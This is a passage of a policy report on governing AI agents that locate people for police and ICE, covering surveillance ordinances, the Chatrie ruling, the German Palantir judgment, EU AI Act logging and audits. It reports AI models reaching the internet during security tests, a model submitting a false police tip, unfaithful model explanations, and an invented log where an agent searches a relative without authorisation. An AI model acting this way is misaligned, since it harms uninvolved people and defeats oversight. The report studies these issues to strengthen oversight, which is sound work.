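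In the third case, police send a contractor a list of names and pay for each address it finds, without using the software themselves. Seattle's ordinance clearly covers this arrangement, because a department that directs an outside company to "acquire or operate surveillance technology on the City's behalf" must follow the same rules as if it had bought the technology itself.

San Diego achieves a similar result through its definition of surveillance technology, which includes the data, analysis or report that the technology produces. Buying the report therefore counts as acquiring the technology. Oakland requires a vote on written agreements to use "surveillance technology or the information it provides".

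Both cities also protect people who give police information for a criminal investigation, and a department could argue that this exception covers a contractor. The exception makes more sense for a shopkeeper who hands over a video, because if it covered every paid search, police could avoid most votes by hiring a company.

San Francisco requires approval for an agreement under which an outside party "regularly provides the Department with data or information" from surveillance technology. A single order might not count as regular, but a monthly order would. It is unclear whether Proposition E's one-year grace period applies, because it covers police who "acquire and/or use" a technology, and in this case the contractor does both. New York requires disclosure if the contractor's system is "operated by or at the direction of the department".

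If ICE hired a contractor whose agent searched for 10,000 people, hundreds of them in Oakland, the city's surveillance ordinance would not apply. The ordinance covers "any department, agency, bureau, and/or subordinate division of the City", and ICE is a federal agency. None of the five cities can require a vote on ICE's software.

A city can still control what data its own police share. Oakland's council must approve agreements to share surveillance data, and Seattle's impact reports must name the outside organisations that will receive it. New York police must log each time they give surveillance data to ICE or Customs and Border Protection, except for some disclosures to criminal task forces. San Diego's exemption for officers on federal task forces creates a larger gap, because those officers could use a tool the council has never reviewed for their federal assignment. Courts can also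 order a city to hand over data, and ICE can buy much of what it needs from data brokers.

### Delay and secrecy

San Diego officials had good reason to complain about delay. KPBS (2023) reported that a year after the ordinance passed, departments had identified hundreds of items that needed review and the council had considered none of them. The council then postponed the deadline for existing technology to September 2026. Under the amended ordinance, staff must send the privacy board at least one existing technology a month, and at that minimum pace 200 items would take more than 16 years.

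Reviews also cost money. Before the ordinance passed, the San Diego Office of the Independent Budget Analyst expected costs for staff time and possibly for consultants and legal claims, and warned that work could suffer if the council did not approve tools already in use. According to Times of San Diego, the mayor's office later complained that parts of the ordinance conflicted with existing city procedures and were hard for departments to interpret. The first version of the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *TRUST Ordinances Compliance Guide* (2026) came out more than three years after the law passed.

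Much of that delay came from a definition broad enough to cover harmless administrative software. The council could narrow the definition without exempting the tools that locate people. San Diego's ordinance also requires the privacy board to rank existing technologies by their potential effect on civil rights, so it can consider the most intrusive ones first. In emergencies, all four cities that require a vote let staff use unapproved technology temporarily, so police looking for an abducted child would not have to wait for a hearing.

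AI agents make the problem of delay worse, because a vendor may update its software every few weeks and a council can't hold a hearing each time. A council could instead approve limits in the use policy, such as letting an agent search only four named databases and requiring an officer's permission before it looks up a relative. The council would then have to vote on an update that added utility records, but not on one that made the agent more accurate. The police contract would have to require the vendor to announce changes that need a vote and keep new features off until the council approves them.

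Police also worry that suspects will learn from disclosure how to avoid detection. This concern has some merit, since if a department revealed which apps supplied its phone-location data, some suspects would delete them. But under an ordinance, police disclose a tool's capabilities and rules, not the names of the people they are looking for. San Diego lets staff leave out sensitive details that would undermine the city's security. New York police may withhold a manufacturer or product name if revealing it would endanger people or interfere with an active investigation, but they must publicly explain why and can't hide the name from the city's investigators.

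Vendors may also want secrecy for commercial reasons. Oakland bans surveillance contracts, including non-disclosure agreements, that conflict with its ordinance, and treats any conflicting terms as void. A company that sold the city an address-finding agent could still ask to protect its source code, but it couldn't use a contract to stop the council from learning which records the agent searches.

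## Limits on joining data sources

Surveillance ordinances mostly control which tools police may use. Other laws control the data, and in the United States most of them apply to one kind of record at a time, such as phone location or tax returns. Germany's constitutional court, by contrast, has ruled that joining records can itself infringe a person's rights, even if police obtained every record lawfully.

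### What joining adds

In the earlier example, an agent found a man through his sister's utility account, her vehicle registration and sightings of her car. None of these records alone shows where he sleeps, but together they suggest it. They also expose a good deal of his sister's private life.

Small facts that reveal little alone can together form a detailed picture, an idea American lawyers call the mosaic theory. AI makes such pictures easier to assemble. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, warns that AI lets agencies analyse people in bulk without suspecting any of them individually.

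Approving databases one at a time leaves most of the possible combinations unexamined. Five databases can form 26 different groups of two or more. The 115 systems on ICE's leaked list form 6,555 pairs, not counting larger groups. No official could assess each pair in advance, so a rule on joining databases has to apply to types of search.

### Phone location after *Chatrie*

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Police looking for evidence of a crime generally need a warrant, but only if what they do legally counts as a "search". Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose this protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to bank records in 1976 and to dialled phone numbers in 1979.

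In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to extend the third-party doctrine to records of which cell towers a phone had used. It held that obtaining seven days of these records was a search. The records revealed far more than bank slips, and people could hardly avoid creating them, because modern life requires a phone. The Court left open whether police could obtain records covering a shorter period without Fourth Amendment scrutiny.

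The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026. After a credit-union robbery in Virginia, police had obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to provide data on phones that were in a particular area at a particular time. Google first gave police an hour of anonymous location data for 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the building. Police picked nine, and Google provided two hours of their movements, including movements outside the area. Police then picked three, and Google gave their names, including Okello Chatrie's.

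The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search, and that Chatrie had chosen to switch on Google's Location History feature. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of the nine justices, rejected both arguments. She wrote that even a single trip to a psychiatrist or a defence lawyer can be private, and that the Fourth Amendment applies however little data officers collect. Google had repeatedly urged users to turn the feature on without explaining how precisely or how often it would record them. A sixth justice, Neil Gorsuch, agreed that police had conducted a search but would have relied on Chatrie's rights in his "papers" and "effects".

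Two of the three dissenters, Justices Samuel Alito and Amy Coney Barrett, thought the data covered only a short period and was shared voluntarily. Alito added that the ruling wouldn't help Chatrie, because courts can admit evidence that police gathered in good faith under a defective warrant. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) agrees that he will probably gain nothing. Google has since moved Location History onto users' own devices, so it can no longer answer such warrants. But many other apps still collect location data, and police who demand it will now normally need a valid warrant.

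The ruling strongly protects phone location data but leaves protection uncertain for the other sources an AI agent might use. The Court compared location data with emails and calendars, and did not consider police joining a utility bill to a car registration. A defendant could argue that a year of plate-reader sightings reveals as much as phone location data does. NACDL's *Chatrie v. United States*, advice from the defence lawyers' association that litigated the case, identifies new arguments against several surveillance technologies.

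Utility records may be harder to protect. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* argues that courts should now ask whether a company was meant to receive the information or was only holding it for the customer. An electricity company needs an address to provide service, so it looks more like an intended recipient. A court could therefore protect the sister's phone location from police but not her utility account.

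There is also some doubt about how the ruling applies to deportation. The Court described the usual need for a warrant in searches for evidence of a crime, but ICE often looks for people in order to make civil immigration arrests.

### Buying what would otherwise need a warrant

*Carpenter* and *Chatrie* were both about data that the government compelled a company to hand over. Agencies can also buy location data from brokers. Resch's *Surveillance for Sale* describes two ways brokers get it. Some pay app developers to include code that collects a phone's location. Others gather it from the automated auctions that sell advertising space, where an app may broadcast a phone's coordinates to many potential bidders. ICE and Customs and Border Protection have both bought phone-location data from brokers. A senator told colleagues in April that FBI director Kash Patel had confirmed his agency was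 buying it too (Congressional Record, 2026).

Agencies argue that *Carpenter* limits what the government can demand, not what it can buy. No court seems to have directly decided whether they are right. For phone location, their argument looks weaker after *Chatrie*. If people don't voluntarily share their movements with Google by using an ordinary phone feature, it is hard to see how they voluntarily share them with a broker they have never heard of. The argument is stronger for an address that someone wrote on a credit application, because neither ruling suggests that police need a warrant to get it.

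A human investigator who buys location data has to decide to buy it. An agent with access to a broker's service could obtain the data halfway through a search because an old address didn't help find the person. If the agency pays by subscription, the request may not appear as a separate charge.

The Government Surveillance Reform Act, a bill introduced in Congress, would ban federal agencies from buying Americans' data from brokers without a warrant, according to a summary from Rep. Lofgren's office. Many of the people ICE looks for are not citizens, so the bill's effect on skip tracing (locating people) would depend on whose data it covers.

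Supporters hoped to attach the ban to the renewal of Section 702, a law that allows surveillance of foreigners abroad. Congress could not agree on a renewal, and the law lapsed on 12 June 2026, though surveillance that a court had already approved may continue until about March 2027. Resch reports that Congress did not enact the broker reforms. Bills still pending when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

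Basic facts about these purchases are not public. Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, called on Congress to make federal law enforcement agencies disclose what data they buy and how they use it. Disclosure would be a smaller reform than a warrant requirement, but it could show whether agencies buy location data for a few serious cases or for every name on a list.

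### What the Privacy Act covers

The Privacy Act of 1974 comes closest to a general American rule on how the federal government reuses personal records. An agency must tell people why it is collecting their information, and can't disclose their records without consent unless an exception applies. One exception allows a "routine use", which the agency must announce publicly and which must be compatible with the original purpose of collection. Another allows disclosure to a law-enforcement agency that asks for particular records in writing.

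These rules limit each transfer between agencies, but they leave large gaps when agencies are trying to locate people. The Privacy Act protects only citizens and lawful permanent residents, so many of the people ICE looks for can't use it. Agencies can exempt many law-enforcement files from parts of the Act. It also doesn't cover a broker's own database, although a contractor that keeps a system of files for an agency may have to follow it.

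Congress added rules on computer matching in 1988. When federal agencies compare databases to check who is entitled to benefits, they need a written agreement and approval from an internal board. Before an agency stops someone's payments because of a match, it must generally verify the information independently, tell the person and give them time to reply.

These rules cover benefits, debts owed to the government and federal payrolls. They would work well for the invented batch, but they don't apply to searches for a wanted person's home. A mistaken match therefore has to pass more checks before an agency can stop someone's disability payment than before officers can be sent to the wrong house.

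### Medicaid and tax records

The Trump administration has given ICE data from two large federal collections, Medicaid and tax records, which people supplied for other reasons. Medicaid is the public health-insurance programme for people on low incomes, and its records are among the health-department data from which ELITE gets addresses. The digital-rights group EFF filed arguments in court against ICE's use of both collections. It accepts that agencies need information to provide services or collect taxes, but objects when the government pools that information for unrelated purposes.

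A group of states sued over the Medicaid data. In August 2025, Vince Chhabria, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily stopped ICE from using data from those states for immigration enforcement. In December he allowed the health department to share basic details such as addresses, phone numbers and immigration status, but still barred it from sharing more sensitive information, such as medical records. He based the permission on an older law that requires federal agencies to give immigration authorities the information they hold on noncitizens' identity and location.

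The compromise protects a patient's diagnosis, but the address is more useful to agencies trying to locate someone. A sick person who fears a visit from ICE may still avoid a clinic.

Tax records have stronger protection. Federal law makes them confidential, but an agency investigating a crime unrelated to tax can request some information about a named person. In April 2025, the Treasury agreed to use this exception to help ICE. ICE later asked the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) about roughly 1.28 million people and received about 47,000 addresses.

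Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly in Washington suspended the sharing in November 2025 after finding that the IRS had probably broken the law. One problem was that the law requires the requesting agency to provide the person's address, and many of ICE's requests lacked a usable one. That requirement makes the exception a poor fit for skip tracing, where the agency is trying to find the address. In February 2026, however, an appeals court in Washington refused to block the agreement in a separate case brought by immigrant-rights groups.

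All of these rulings were preliminary, and later decisions may have changed what ICE can receive. The lawsuits also concern only whether ICE may have each set of records. The rulings do not determine which other databases an AI agent may search with an address that ICE obtained lawfully.

### The German judgment

German judges examined the joining of data sources by police in the state of Hesse. In 2017 the state bought Gotham, an analysis platform from Palantir, which also built ELITE, and police ran it under the name hessenDATA. It automatically drew on three police databases and could also analyse phone records, the contents of seized phones and internal police messages. About 2,100 people had access, and police used it in around 14,000 cases a year.

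In 2018, Hesse passed a law authorising the platform. Hamburg passed a similar law in 2019 but had not yet used it. Both laws let police analyse stored data to avert a danger or as a precaution against serious crimes that might happen. About 12,000 of Hesse's 14,000 annual cases were precautionary.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023) struck down the precautionary power in both states on 16 February. The power to avert a danger survived because the complainants had not argued their challenge to it in enough detail.

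The court started from the right to informational self-determination, a person's right to control the use of their personal data. Under existing German law, police need a separate legal basis to reuse data for a new purpose. If they collected the data by an especially intrusive method, the new purpose must generally be important enough to justify collecting it that way again.

The judges decided that those rules were not always enough, because they came from a time when people did most of the reviewing and linking, and staff hours limited what police could learn. Automated analysis removes that limit and can produce profiles of a person's movements, behaviour and relationships that no manual search could. The judges therefore treated the analysis as a separate interference with people's rights that needs its own justification.

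How strong that justification must be depends on what data police may use and how they may analyse it. Checking a name against a few police files is a minor interference. The interference is more serious if the system connects to the internet, handles data on large numbers of uninvolved people, or makes its own assessment of a person. Requiring an officer to add files by hand, or legally limiting how many matching steps the software can take before a person intervenes, makes it less serious.

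For a serious interference, the court set two conditions:

- Police must be protecting something especially important, such as a person's life, physical safety or freedom, or the security of the state.
- There must be a "sufficiently identifiable danger". Specific facts must show roughly what may happen, that it could happen within a foreseeable time, and which people are likely to be involved. General experience is not enough.

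A less serious interference may need to meet only one of these conditions, in a somewhat weaker form. The simplest searches may need to meet only the ordinary rules on reusing data. If a legislature wants to let police search before there is an identifiable danger, it must write the main limits on data and methods into the law itself and explicitly rule out self-learning systems. Police must also give written reasons in each case for including particular datasets.

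Hesse's government had a serious argument for the platform because its police had struggled with disconnected systems. Poor information-sharing had been a particular problem during a series of murders by the neo-Nazi group NSU. The court accepted that making police more effective was a legitimate aim and ruled that automated analysis could be constitutional with proper limits.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court declared Hamburg's provision on automated data analysis void but let Hesse keep using its own until 30 September 2023 under strict conditions. Police needed concrete grounds to suspect a particularly serious crime and to expect similar crimes that would endanger life or the state. They also had to leave out data obtained by the most intrusive methods, such as bugging homes, tapping phones and using informants.

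### How German states responded

The states kept the technology and rewrote their laws. Hesse passed a new version of its law in the summer of 2023. On the day of the judgment, Bavaria's interior minister promised a legal basis for his state's own platform, VeRA (Euro Security, 2023), and the state's parliament passed one in 2024. Baden-Württemberg approved similar powers in late 2025.

Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, the civil-liberties group that organised the original complaints, filed another against Bavaria's law in 2025. It objects to the systems' "by-catch", people the software can connect to a suspect just because they share an address or a football club. A May 2023 resolution by Germany's data-protection authorities, Datenschutzkonferenz's *Verfassungsrechtliche Anforderungen bei automatisierter Datenanalyse durch Polizei und Nachrichtendienste beachten!*, applied the judgment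 to intelligence services as well as police.

German police still join data after the judgment, but it forced elected legislators to debate the limits and put them in a public law. No American legislature has had to do this before ICE can search several databases together.

### Who authorised the search for the sister?

Suppose the man is one of the 10,000 names in the batch. The agent opens a plate-reader database to follow his sister's car, although it had not needed that database for the previous hundred names.

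ICE supplied the man's name, the vendor gave the agent its tools, and a data broker approved the vendor's account. Each authorised something that made the search of the sister possible, but the software, rather than any of them, decided that her movements were worth examining.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson identified a similar problem in *Chatrie*. In a separate opinion that one other justice joined, she argued that the warrant was invalid at its second and third steps because it let officers choose whose data to examine more closely without returning to a judge, which gave them a "roving commission". Police had initially asked for further data on all 19 users and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. Even for the nine they settled on, the data showed some people's trips to homes, a school and a hospital.

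The majority left the warrant's validity to a lower court, so her view is not the law. Her view also helps only if police need a warrant. But an agent makes the problem worse, because an officer might not choose the next person either, and a broker that earns money from searches has little reason to push back as Google did.

| Rule | What it mainly limits | Effect on the search for the sister |
|---|---|---|
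| Fourth Amendment | Searches by the government, including demands for phone location | Probably none for her utility account; police would normally need a warrant to demand her phone's location |
| Privacy Act | How federal agencies share and use their own files | Little or none if her records come from a broker |
| Medicaid and tax rulings | Which federal records ICE may receive | None if her records come from elsewhere |
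| German judgment | How police join and analyse records | A law would have to allow this kind of search and set conditions for it |

The German approach fits the agent best because it covers the method as well as the data. The agent connects to the internet, takes many steps without human involvement and includes people whom nobody suspects in its searches. The court treated each of these as a reason for stricter rules. If a German court considered the whole batch a serious interference, police would need specific facts about a danger for each search, and an expired visa would not provide such facts.

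The comparison has limits. The judgment concerned police trying to prevent future crimes, not officers looking for a named person with a warrant, and a search that starts from a name is less intrusive than a hunt for suspicious patterns. A language model that stops learning before the vendor sells it also may not count as "self-learning". People in Germany must register their address with the local authorities, so German police need skip tracing less and lose less from restrictions on it.

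An agency that grants permission source by source could have foreseen that the agent would open utility records, but not that it would find the sister there. The agency can easily foresee, though, that some searches will lead to relatives, and a rule requiring an officer to approve each of those searches would cover her. The agency could also keep phone location switched off until an officer has a warrant.

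These limits would require a manageable amount of work. Suppose ordinary records settle 6,000 of the 10,000 names and the agent asks to investigate one relative for each of the other 4,000. At three minutes a request, an officer would spend 200 hours on them, less than a third of the time needed to review the 8,000 finished files for five minutes each. Some officers would approve nearly every request out of habit. But each approval would at least be recorded under an officer's name, and the officer would decide before the agent had searched the relative's records.

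## Records of what an agent did

An officer who approves or rejects an address found by an AI agent needs an account of how the agent found it, as does anyone who examines the case later. An auditor needs to know which records led to the address. A judge needs evidence that the agency kept to its own limits. A defence lawyer needs records to request, and Cybercheck's were missing. If nobody recorded the search, these people can examine only the address and the software, which may have changed since the search.

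Records can also reveal problems that nobody noticed at the time. On 23 July 2026 the AI company Anthropic began reading stored transcripts of cybersecurity tests on its Claude models. It found signs that models had reached the internet, stopped all such tests the same day, and eventually traced the earliest incidents to April.

### What to record

An action log for target location should contain:

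- the exact instruction, the identifiers the agency supplied, and who asked for the search and why
- the versions of the model, the agent software and each tool, with the list of sources the agent could use
- every query, with its source, its time and the legal authority for it, such as a warrant or an officer's approval
- a copy of every result, including empty ones and any that point to a different address
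- all the candidate addresses and their scores
- everything the agent sent to anyone outside the agency
- the reviewer's decision, the reasons for it, and which records the reviewer opened
- what officers found when they went to the address

Results that contradict the agent's conclusion are the easiest to leave out of the record, because a contractor that earns a bonus for a confirmed address gains nothing by delivering evidence against it. In the last entry, officers should record whom they found at the address, or that nobody answered the door. "Verified" is too vague, since ICE also uses it for inconclusive visits.

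Agents can do more than search. In 2026, Claude submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website, and a spam filter caught it before it reached detectives, according to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026).

### One name from the batch

Suppose name 4,217 of the 10,000 is Mark Doyle, whose last known address is two years old, and the agency has told the agent to find his current home address. This invented log leaves out the version numbers and the full text of the results.

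| Time | Action | Authority | Result | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:14:05 | Agent searches his old phone number in a broker's database | Case file | Utility account of Anna Doyle, 31 Mill Road | Same surname, probably a relative |
| 02:14:11 | Agent searches his name and birth date in the same database | Case file | Lease in his name at 8 Park Street, signed seven weeks ago | Only one source, so low priority |
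| 02:14:18 | Agent searches for Anna Doyle in vehicle registrations | None recorded | Grey Honda | He may use her car |
| 02:14:30 | Agent searches the Honda's plate in plate-reader records | None recorded | Outside 57 Hill Street on 19 of the last 30 nights | He probably sleeps there |
| 02:14:40 | Agent ranks the addresses | Case file | Hill Street 91, Mill Road 64, Park Street 38 | Hill Street has recent, repeated sightings |
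| 10:32 | Reviewer approves Hill Street after four minutes | Agency policy | Reviewer opened no source records | None given |
| Six days later | Officers visit Hill Street | Supervisor's order | Anna Doyle's boyfriend lives there; no sign of Mark | None |

The finished file contained the Hill Street address, a score of 91 and Anna Doyle's name. The agency would learn from that file and the failed visit only that the address was wrong. The log shows that the agent had already found a recent lease in the man's own name and ranked it last. The agent marked the lease down for having a single source, but the Hill Street address also had only one. That source located his sister's car, and the log contains no evidence that he was in it.

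The lease doesn't prove that he lives on Park Street, since he might have signed it for someone else. But a reviewer who had seen it would have had a good reason to check Park Street first.

The log also records two searches about Anna Doyle that nobody authorised. If the agency requires an officer's approval before the agent investigates a relative, the agent broke that rule, and would have even if the address had been right.

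Once an agency understands why an agent gave the wrong address, it can search the agent's logs for other files with the same error. In this case, the agent ranked an address linked to a relative's car above the one on a lease in the person's own name. If the agency found 140 such files, it could hold them back before officers visited any more wrong homes. Auditors could also draw samples from the logs.

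### Why running the search again is not enough

When someone complains about a search done by an agent, repeating the search is often not an adequate substitute for having kept a log. It is adequate for a fixed formula such as DRN's.

A language model usually picks its words partly at random from the likely candidates, so the same instruction can lead an agent to run different searches. If the agent has a 95% chance of repeating its earlier choice at each of ten steps, a second run has only about a 60% chance of matching the first at all ten (0.95¹⁰).

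The vendor may also have replaced the model since the first search, and the records change. Brokers update their files, people edit their social media pages, and some plate-reader systems delete sightings after 30 days. By the time Anna Doyle's boyfriend complains, the sightings that led officers to his door may no longer exist. The log needs a copy of what the agent saw, because a link to the source may later lead to something else.

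With those copies, an investigator can check each step without running the agent. Repeating the search is still useful for testing how stable the answer is. If the agent chooses Hill Street in only 11 of 20 runs on the same saved records, a score of 91 is hard to defend.

The "stated reason" column needs more caution than the others. Software around the model can record queries and results as they happen, but the model writes its own explanation, which may not describe what determined its choice. In a 2023 experiment that Relins and Birks cite, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models example questions whose correct answer was always "A". The models began to favour "A" on new questions, and wrote plausible step-by-step justifications that almost never mentioned the pattern. Relins and Birks conclude that a police reviewer can't tell whether a model's justification gives the real basis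 for its choice or is just the most plausible story it could produce afterwards.

An investigator can test an agent's stated reason for a decision by changing the relevant facts. In the Doyle case, the stated reason for ranking the lease last was that only one source supported it. The investigator could add a second source to the saved records and run the ranking 20 more times. If the lease still comes last, the number of sources probably wasn't the reason.

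Relins and Birks think these problems are serious enough that police should pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers have evidence about how it behaves in each kind of police work. They argue, in part, that nobody can define a correct answer for open-ended outputs such as intelligence summaries. That argument applies less to locating people, since a person either lives at an address or doesn't. An agency that records the outcome of every visit could produce much of the evidence they want, but its mistaken visits would harm people while it gathered that evidence.

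### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes logging a legal duty for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat an agent's linked actions as one system, so a vendor couldn't avoid that label by splitting the search for Mark Doyle into a phone lookup, a plate search and a ranking and describing each as harmless. The guidelines also cover contractors that work on an authority's behalf. They state that human review, one of DHS's main arguments about ELITE, isn't enough on its own to take a system out of the high-risk category.

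Whether an address search is high-risk under EU law depends on its purpose. Profiling people during a criminal investigation is high-risk, and the EU's definition of profiling includes automated predictions of a person's location or movements. An agent looking for a robbery suspect would probably be high-risk, although the Commission excludes plate readers that only identify vehicles.

A search for someone the government wants to deport might not qualify. The guidelines exclude administrative proceedings from the police category. The migration category lists four uses, such as assessing asylum claims, and the closest to skip tracing is detecting, recognising or identifying people. An agent that starts with a known name and looks for an address doesn't obviously do any of those. If a European agency began buying the kind of search that ICE buys most, the Act might not cover it.

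Where the Act applies, the system must automatically record events throughout its life. Providers and the authorities that use the system must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The authority must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and power to do it, and they must be able to disregard the system's output or stop the system. Before first using the system, a public authority must also assess its effect on fundamental rights. The assessment must cover which groups of people the system is likely to affect and what the authority will do if something goes wrong. For an agent that finds addresses, those groups should include relatives of the people it is used to locate.

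The Act is less specific about what goes into the log. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, it lists minimum contents, such as the database searched and the staff who verified the match, but it has no equivalent list for address searches. Technical standards might eventually provide one, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the updated version of European Parliament Research's timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

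Those delays helped persuade the EU to postpone the rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start of the high-risk duties for police and migration systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems on the market before then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A police force could buy an agent in November 2027 and use it for more than two and a half years without the logs the Act requires. An agent that its vendor updates often might lose the exemption sooner, depending on whether a new model counts as a significant design change.

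A 2016 directive on police data already requires European police to log each time someone consults or discloses personal data in an automated system. The logs must show why and when this happened and, if possible, who did it. They should capture many of an agent's queries to police files, but not how the agent ranked the results.

High-risk systems also go into an EU database, but under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 49*, only the Commission and certain national authorities may view the entries for police and migration systems. Providers of these systems don't have to describe the data a system uses or how it works. Statewatch's *Annex II*, a copy of the list of required details, shows that they don't submit instructions for use either. An inspector could learn from the database that a police force has an address-finding agent, but would have to ask which records it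 searches.

The postponement doesn't mention the article on registration, which formally began to apply in August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system don't apply until December 2027, so it is hard to see how anyone could enforce registration before then.

### A retention rule from California

California's SB 524, in force since 1 January 2026, offers a simpler answer to how long police should keep such records. The law covers reports that officers write with AI. Each page must disclose the use of AI and name the program, and the officer must sign to confirm that the facts are correct. The department must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report. It must also keep an audit trail showing who used the AI and which video and audio recordings it drew on.

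Before the law, departments could end up with no record of the draft. In 2025 EFF found that Draft One, Axon's widely used report-writing product, did not save its drafts. If an officer repeated an error from the report in testimony, nobody could tell whether the officer or the software had made it.

SB 524 wouldn't cover most uses of agents to locate people, because an address that an agent delivers isn't an official report and a state law about local police reports doesn't bind ICE. The law's retention rule would still work well for logs of an agent's actions. Under a similar rule, an agency would keep the log for as long as it keeps any file that relies on the address.

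Keeping logs for longer than the EU's six-month minimum is much safer. Christopher Gatlin spent 16 months in jail after a mistaken facial-recognition match. If an agent's search had led to his arrest and police had kept the log for only six months, they could have deleted it while he was still in jail.

### Approval once, or supervision throughout

A log is most useful if someone reads it while the agent is still running. Public agencies aren't usually organised to do that. Schmitz and colleagues interviewed six officials from federal, state and city agencies in Germany, who said that oversight mostly stopped after approval. Only one mentioned a body with formal authority specifically over AI. Some said colleagues narrowed projects before the compliance office saw them, to avoid a dispute.

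The interviewees had all taken a course on AI in government that one of the researchers coordinated, so they probably knew more about the subject than most officials, and oversight in other agencies may well be weaker.

A one-time approval can miss later changes in how an agent behaves. Suppose an agency approves an address-finding agent in January, and in March the vendor installs a model that starts looking up relatives much earlier in each search. The agency has no new project or data source, so nothing triggers another review. The agency could see the change in the agent's log within a day if someone tracked how many queries were about people it hadn't asked the agent to find.

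The agent spent 35 seconds on Mark Doyle. At that rate, 50 copies running at once could finish all 10,000 names in just under two hours, long before a quarterly evaluation or even a weekly meeting, so a supervisor needs limits that work automatically.

The software can enforce a list of permitted sources. If the agent tries to open any other source, the software blocks the query and logs the attempt. A sudden rise in blocked attempts would be a useful sign that the agent's behaviour had changed.

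Another safeguard is to require an officer's approval before the agent starts a new kind of search, such as one about a relative or one that moves from address records to records of someone's movements. In the invented log, the agent would have paused at 02:14:18 for an officer to decide whether it could look up Anna Doyle. The officer would have seen the lease on Park Street and might have told the agent to check that first.

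A named person also needs the authority to stop the agent. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which came out of a three-day workshop with 30 experts, argues that oversight requires the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, formal authority, and a procedure to follow. It also warns that another company may control the logs a supervisor needs. In ICE's skip-tracing programme, that company would often be the contractor, so the supervisor's access would depend on the contract.

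The supervisor should know in advance when to use that authority. Suppose the agency expects 15% of addresses to be wrong. If officers visit 20 randomly chosen addresses and at least eight are wrong, the agent is almost certainly doing worse than expected, because bad luck alone would produce that result less than 1% of the time. The supervisor should then stop the remaining searches and recall the files that field offices already have.

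Schmitz and colleagues would leave much of the daily supervision to the department that uses the agent, because its staff understand the work, but keep some central oversight in case the software starts to shape their judgement. A unit whose managers count arrests will also be reluctant to stop an agent that finds people to arrest, so a privacy officer or inspector outside the department should be able to stop it too.

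### Cost, secrecy and the privacy of the log

Storing these records is cheap. If the agent runs 30 searches per name and the system saves a megabyte per search, the batch of 10,000 names takes up 300 gigabytes. ICE's full docket of 1.5 million cases would take up 45 terabytes, which would fit on three large hard drives, not counting backups.

The other burdens are greater. Data brokers may forbid customers to keep copies of the data they buy, or charge extra for it. Older police databases may not record queries in a usable form, and Schmitz and colleagues advise designers not to assume that they can observe every step in a government process. If an officer phones a landlord to check an address, someone has to enter the call by hand. An agency can reduce the work by first requiring complete logs from the agent, whose steps are already digital, and then extending the requirement to older systems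 as it replaces them.

Police also have good reasons to keep logs secret. A fugitive who saw the log of an active search would learn which friends officers had looked at and which they had missed. Vendors may worry that competitors will learn how their products choose searches. These are strong arguments against publishing a log, but they don't justify failing to keep one. An agency can restrict access to a live case's log to the investigating team and a supervisor, then open it to auditors or a court later. The log also doesn't need to contain the vendor's source code.

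The privacy objection is harder to answer because a complete log of the batch would hold detailed results on up to 24,000 associates in one place. A thief or a curious officer could learn more from it than from the finished files. Jenkins and colleagues call this a paradox, because the records that make an agent accountable can themselves become a form of surveillance. They suggest dividing the log into layers, limiting each person's access by job, and using cryptographic checks to detect altered entries.

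An agency could keep two records of every search. The first would list the time, source, authority and type of query, but no personal details. The second would hold the results and stay sealed unless they were needed for a complaint, an audit or a court case. If the agent searched for a relative of the person it was trying to locate, and officers never acted on the results, the agency could delete them after a fixed period, once the time for complaints had passed. But most relatives will never know about the search, so they can't complain. Deleting the results early protects relatives from a leak but also destroys their evidence, so the agency should at least let an independent auditor examine a sample before it deletes anything.

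The agent should have no access to old logs. Otherwise, it could use what it learned about a woman while looking for her brother to find her friends or neighbours, and the oversight records would become another database for locating people. The system should also record who opens each log, so that there is a record if an officer uses one to look up a former partner.

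## Audits of performance and use

An action log covers one search at a time, while an audit examines many searches together to find out how often something goes wrong. An accuracy audit measures how often a system's results are right. A compliance audit checks whether staff used the system as its rules allow. An effects audit measures the system's effects on people and crime. An agent that always found the right address by running unauthorized searches on relatives would do well in an accuracy audit but badly in a compliance audit.

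Nobody appears to have published an audit of an agent that finds addresses, so audits of older policing software are the best available guide.

### How often the software was right

ShotSpotter uses a network of microphones and software to detect possible gunshots and calculate where they came from. A company employee listens to each recording, and if the employee thinks it was a gun, police go to the location. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) examined what officers reported after all 50,176 alerts that police had responded to over 17 months. Officers had recorded evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 cases.

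That is 9.1% of all the alerts, or 10.9% of the 41,830 for which anyone recorded an outcome. The inspectors could show that police rarely found evidence when they arrived, but not how many alerts were correct. An alert that led to no evidence could still have been a real gunshot, because the shooter may have left before police got there.

Because the inspectors started from alerts, they also couldn't count shootings that the microphones missed. Type Investigations (2024) reported that ShotSpotter had routinely failed to detect shootings in the area it covered. An audit of the invented batch would likewise miss the 2,000 people the agent couldn't find if it checked only the 8,000 delivered addresses.

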